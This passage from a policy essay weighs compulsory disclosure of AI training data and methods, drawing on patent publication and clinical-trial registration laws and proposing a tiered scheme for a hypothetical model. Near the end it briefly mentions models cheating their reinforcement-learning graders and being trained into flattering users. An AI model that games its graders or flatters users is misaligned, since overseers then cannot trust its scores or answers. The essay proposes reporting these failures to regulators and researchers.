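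Some evidence exists on which effect is larger, though it comes from patents. The United States used to keep most patent applications secret until it granted the patent. A 1999 law required it to publish most of them 18 months after filing, which brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half on average. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared the affected US patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change didn't affect. Later inventors cited the US patents sooner and more often. Patents that had been very similar to one another became less so, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort on inventions someone else had already made.

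Investment didn't fall, either. Hegde and colleagues found that companies raised their research spending in fields where patents took a long time to be granted, which is where earlier publication made the most difference. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with a 4% increase in spending.

I would be wrong to carry that 4% straight over to AI — and so would any legislator.

The Cato Institute explains that a patent is a temporary monopoly granted in exchange for technical information, and the US Supreme Court has called disclosure the "quid pro quo of the right to exclude". An AI developer forced to publish its training recipe would get no monopoly in return. Inventors can also keep an idea secret by not patenting it, a choice that a compulsory rule would take away from AI developers. The finding about duplicated work probably applies better to AI, because it depends only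 on researchers knowing what others have already tried.

### Which details would help an attacker or a rival state

OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. The case for secrecy is much stronger for training techniques than for anything else. A technique can be described briefly, works for anyone with enough chips, and stays public once someone posts it. DAPO's five changes would fit on a page, and together they added 20 points on a hard mathematics test. A government that wanted a stronger model for cyberattacks could apply such changes immediately.

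Developers can disclose their test methods and data provenance, meaning where the data came from and by what right they used it, without making anyone more dangerous. For example, a company could disclose that it licensed a newspaper's archive, or explain how it counted test questions that overlapped with its training data.

| Information | Gain for a rival with many chips | Gain for a malicious user with few |
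|---|---|---|
| Names of data sources, and licences | Some ideas about what to collect | Almost none |
| Total training compute | A rough idea of the cost | None |
| Contamination method and results | Almost none | Almost none |
| Exact data mixture | Saves many experiments on small models | Little |
| Reinforcement-learning settings and graders | Possibly a large gain in ability | Cheaper fine-tuning of an open-weight model |
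| Documents removed because they were dangerous | Little | A reading list |

The last row is an exception to the rule that disclosing provenance is harmless. A developer that filters out papers on making viruses more infectious should report that it has such a filter, but not which papers it removed.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, accepts that transparency can conflict with security, trade secrets and privacy, but argues that careful rules can prevent most of the harm to them. For example, developers can publish general details about a risk without making it worse, especially if other models have already shown the same risk.

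Computer-security researchers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while their design stays secret. They usually recommend publishing the design and protecting a small key. This doesn't work well for AI training, where the design is the valuable part and there is no key to withhold. However, secrecy has not stopped foreign developers from obtaining capable methods, and American laboratories have learned from what the Chinese company DeepSeek published. A compulsory rule in the US alone would make this exchange of methods more one-sided, which is a reason to exempt only techniques from the rule.

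### Startups and open projects

Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) warned that startups might not have the resources to comply with AB 412. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, said a developer that didn't answer a copyright holder's request within 30 days could owe at least $1,000 per violation. A later amendment exempted universities and governments, but EFF complained that the exemption left out other non-commercial and open-source projects. Volunteers who adapt models in their spare time can't hire people to answer these requests, as a large company can.

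Existing law covers quite small companies. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that AB 2013 also applies to those who substantially modify or fine-tune a model. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen can describe only its own examples, because Alibaba has never published Qwen's pre-training data.

The burden of compulsory disclosure depends heavily on what the law requires. Tracing the owner of every web page would be too expensive for any developer. Reporting the number of tokens, the type of chip and the training hours takes almost no extra work, since the training software records them anyway. Ai2 already publishes far more than any current law requires. Open projects face an unfair risk because people can search a published dataset for infringing material but can't search a secret one. A law that made only the secretive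 companies more open would reduce that disadvantage.

### Disclosure that companies can withdraw

Without a law, a company can stop disclosing whenever it likes, as some of the companies whose transparency scores fell in 2025 had done. Competition also discourages voluntary disclosure, because a company that publishes alone gives its rivals information without getting any in return. If the law required every company to publish, each would also receive information from its rivals.

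So far, the EU's form has added information, at least in OpenAI's case. A sceptic could still argue that legal minimums tend to become maximums, and companies may yet file the form and point to it when anyone asks for more.

### What happened when clinical trials became public

In 2007 the US Congress passed a disclosure law for medicine, the FDA Amendments Act, which requires sponsors to post information about many clinical trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Before then, drug companies often published the trials that went well and not the others, so doctors saw mainly the more favorable results.

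*Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American academic organisations, lists the main duties of trial sponsors. A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and state which outcomes it will measure, and when. It must post the results, including deaths and serious side effects, within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Because the outcomes are named early, a sponsor can't measure ten things and report only the one that improved.

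*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law doesn't cover most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the site, including the earliest drug trials and all observational studies.

Several teams have measured what changed:

| Trials | Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs | Registered | 64% | 100% |
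| The same trials | Results posted | 10% | 100% |
| Cancer trials | Results reported within 24 months | 5.1% (ended by 2007) | 39.1% (ended in 2017) |
| Trials behind approvals of high-risk heart devices | Results posted | Lower | 85% |

The first two rows come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, which also examined what happened to disappointing trials. Before the law, companies left 10 of 29 such trials unpublished and published another seven in a misleading way. Afterwards, they left none of six unpublished and misreported one. This is encouraging, but six trials are very few, and an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the law had no effect.

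The cancer figures come from *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which followed 12,240 trials. Some of those trials fell outside the law, so the 39.1% figure doesn't measure how many sponsors obeyed it. None of these comparisons isolates the law's effect, because leading medical journals also refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, and that rule alone would have raised registration.

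*Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, the study of heart devices, found that registration and reporting increased after the law, but found no improvement in how accurately the published papers described their outcomes.

### Eighteen years without a fine

The FDA can fine sponsors who don't report. According to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, the agency had sent eight warning letters by May 2026 and had never imposed a fine. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, blames the wording of the law, because FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

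In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had posted no results. TranspariMED reports that an independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5%, so the size of the problem is in dispute. Sponsors that do report are often late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average study took longer than the one-year limit to report results.

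Based on its experience with regulators in Europe, TranspariMED expected the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, feared they would be "more symbolic than substantive". Nobody has published a count of the results yet. The FDA has since become a little stricter. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that it sent formal letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. There are still no fines, so nobody can measure their effect.

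Europe's experience is similar. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites a study that found half of all medicine trials broke a new EU transparency law. In July, the European Medicines Agency announced measures to improve reporting, a month after 20 health groups wrote to complain.

In these data, sponsors almost always complied when they needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, but much less often when they didn't. AI companies in the United States don't need approval to release a model, so unless an AI disclosure law were enforced, it would probably work more like the law on cancer trials than the law on approved drugs.

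The comparison also fails because a clinical trial tests one treatment for an outcome chosen in advance and ends on a definite date, while an AI developer runs hundreds of experiments, tests the model on dozens of benchmarks along the way and keeps training it after release. The developer could still adopt the most useful part of trial registration by naming its main tests before the final training run.

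ClinicalTrials.gov shows how well a drug worked and what harm it did. It doesn't show how to manufacture the drug, and a patent usually stops competitors from copying it anyway. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring developers to disclose test results, contamination and failures. The trial law never required anything comparable to publishing data mixtures or reinforcement-learning settings, so it isn't a precedent for requiring that. Patients also accept a personal risk when they join a trial, which gives them a stronger moral claim to the results than chatbot users have.

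### Choosing who has to disclose

Compute and revenue thresholds can spare small developers, but both can also exempt widely known models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took too little compute to reach the threshold in SB 53 or the one for the EU's stricter duties, and the further training for R1 added little, although millions of people downloaded R1. A revenue threshold would exempt university projects, but it might also exempt a famous model from a company like DeepSeek, which has hedge fund financing and doesn't need to earn much from customers.

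The number of users is a better guide to how many people rely on a company's claims, and compute to how dangerous the model might be. A law could use either as a trigger, as the House bill on foundation models does. It would need to require companies near the threshold to report their compute, since a regulator can't apply the threshold without those figures. The FDA's trouble in working out which trials count is a good argument for a simple test.

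### Confidential filing and outside auditors

A developer could also give sensitive details to a regulator instead of the public, as it already must in the EU when asked. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) writes that this would give the US government a closer look at the process. Anthropic has redacted this sort of information from public reports for fear of helping competitors.

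Confidential filing protects secrets but does little good if nobody reads the files. Shen and colleagues doubt that most agencies have the staff to review them, because even food regulators with plenty of scientists couldn't keep up with vitamin labels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* prefers public disclosure because journalists, academics and campaigners can then help hold companies to account.

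Auditors could review the technical disclosures. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new Californian laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia already have such laws. If a state decides who may call themselves an auditor, companies will find it harder to choose a lenient one. However, auditors can check only what the law or their contract requires, so recognition alone won't make companies open their training data.

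### Publishing late

The patent system's 18-month delay would have advantages for AI disclosure. By the time a method was published, the company would have replaced the model once or twice, and the method would have lost most of its commercial value. It would still be useful to science, because researchers keep using results of that age. They relied on Chinchilla's faulty formula for two years before anyone corrected it.

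Delaying disclosure is a poor solution for contamination, because people choose a model when it comes out and need to know then whether its scores are real. It also offers limited protection against a rival state that is two years behind, because an 18-month-old recipe would still be new to it. A regulator could extend the delay for a particular technique if the company gave specific reasons. The US government can already order a patent application to be kept secret for national security reasons.

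### A search box for the training data

Shen and colleagues describe a form of access in which someone submits a document and learns only whether it is in the training data. No current law requires this. A novelist could submit a chapter, and a researcher could submit 500 test questions. If Wren's makers had offered this access, anyone with the reading test could have found the contamination in an afternoon.

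Such a tool would serve authors, safety researchers and buyers. But an exact search misses translations and rewordings, as DeepSeek's ten-word filter does, and a loose search would produce false matches with common phrases. The developer would have to limit queries, because a competitor could send millions of them to map the dataset. An auditor would also have to confirm that the tool searches all of the data, since the developer runs it.

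The alternative to compulsory disclosure is to prompt the finished model for evidence of what it was trained on, which is less reliable. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data. An author who gets a model to reproduce her paragraph therefore has not conclusively proved that the developer copied it.

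### Protecting those who report honestly

If honest reporting can cost a company $600 million, as in the example of the books, a law can encourage it by either raising the penalty for lying or lowering the cost of honesty. The strongest protection would bar courts from using a disclosure as evidence. Companies would have much less to fear, but authors could no longer use the disclosure in court, which was their main reason for wanting it.

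A limit on damages seems fairer. A company that listed its sources by a deadline would still have to pay for works it had used unlawfully, but would know the maximum it could owe. Authors would receive less in some cases they could have won, but would also be paid for uses of their work they would never have discovered. The law could also excuse good-faith mistakes, so that companies don't hedge their reports with phrases like "may include".

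In the US, only Congress could offer most of this, because copyright is federal law. EFF argues that even AB 412's reporting duties may conflict with that law. A state can therefore require honest reports but can't remove companies' main reason for avoiding them.

### One way to divide the information

Suppose a large company releases a model called Heron, which has 20 million monthly users and took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The law could divide the information about Heron like this:

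| Information | Public, at release | Auditor | Regulator | No one outside, at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Main sources by name, with rounded shares | Exact mixture, and a search of all the data | Complete list of datasets | Downloadable copies of private data |
| Training compute | Total for the final run, type of chip and GPU hours | Computing records | Total including experiments | What each experiment tested |
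| Reinforcement-learning method | What the training rewarded, and who or what graded it | Graders and samples of the tasks | Any known way in which the model cheated the graders | Exact settings and code, for 18 months |
| Contamination tests | Method, benchmarks, matches, and scores without the matching questions | Its own search, including reworded questions | Nothing beyond the public report | Nothing |

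Contamination results are published in full because they reveal almost no company secrets and readers need them to judge whether to believe the scores. The auditor's search is necessary because a company could choose a matching rule that finds few matches. If the auditor tests for overlap with unpublished questions, it has to keep them private, or they will end up in the next model's training data.

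The company also discloses its compute figures to the public. Rivals learn roughly what Heron cost, which they could probably have guessed, but not how to spend the money better. Outsiders can compare the FLOP with the GPU hours, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, and the auditor can compare both with the company's records. The regulator needs the larger total to check whether the company has left large runs out of its reports.

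The hardest decision is how much of the data mixture to disclose, and to whom. Rounded to the nearest 10%, Olmo 3's mixture would be 80% web pages, 10% academic PDFs and 10% code. These figures give readers a fair picture without revealing the weighting of 480 groups of web pages, which took much of the experimental work. Authors would get the names of the main sources and, ideally, the search tool. The regulator would hold the complete list, so that omitting a dataset would be an offence and an engineer who noticed the omission would have a specific violation to report.

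For reinforcement learning, the public version covers what the company rewarded, since this helps to explain how Heron behaves. If the company rewarded answers that users liked, for example, researchers would know to test for flattery. The public version leaves out the training settings, which a rival or a hostile state would want most. The regulator doesn't get them either, because it has little use for details such as the learning rate and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

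The drawback of that last choice is that for 18 months, a laboratory that tried Heron's method and got a much worse score, as the DAPO team first did with DeepSeek's, couldn't tell whether the claim was false or the description incomplete. The auditor could determine whether the claim was false by inspecting the training logs, but only if its contract covered the accuracy of the training report.
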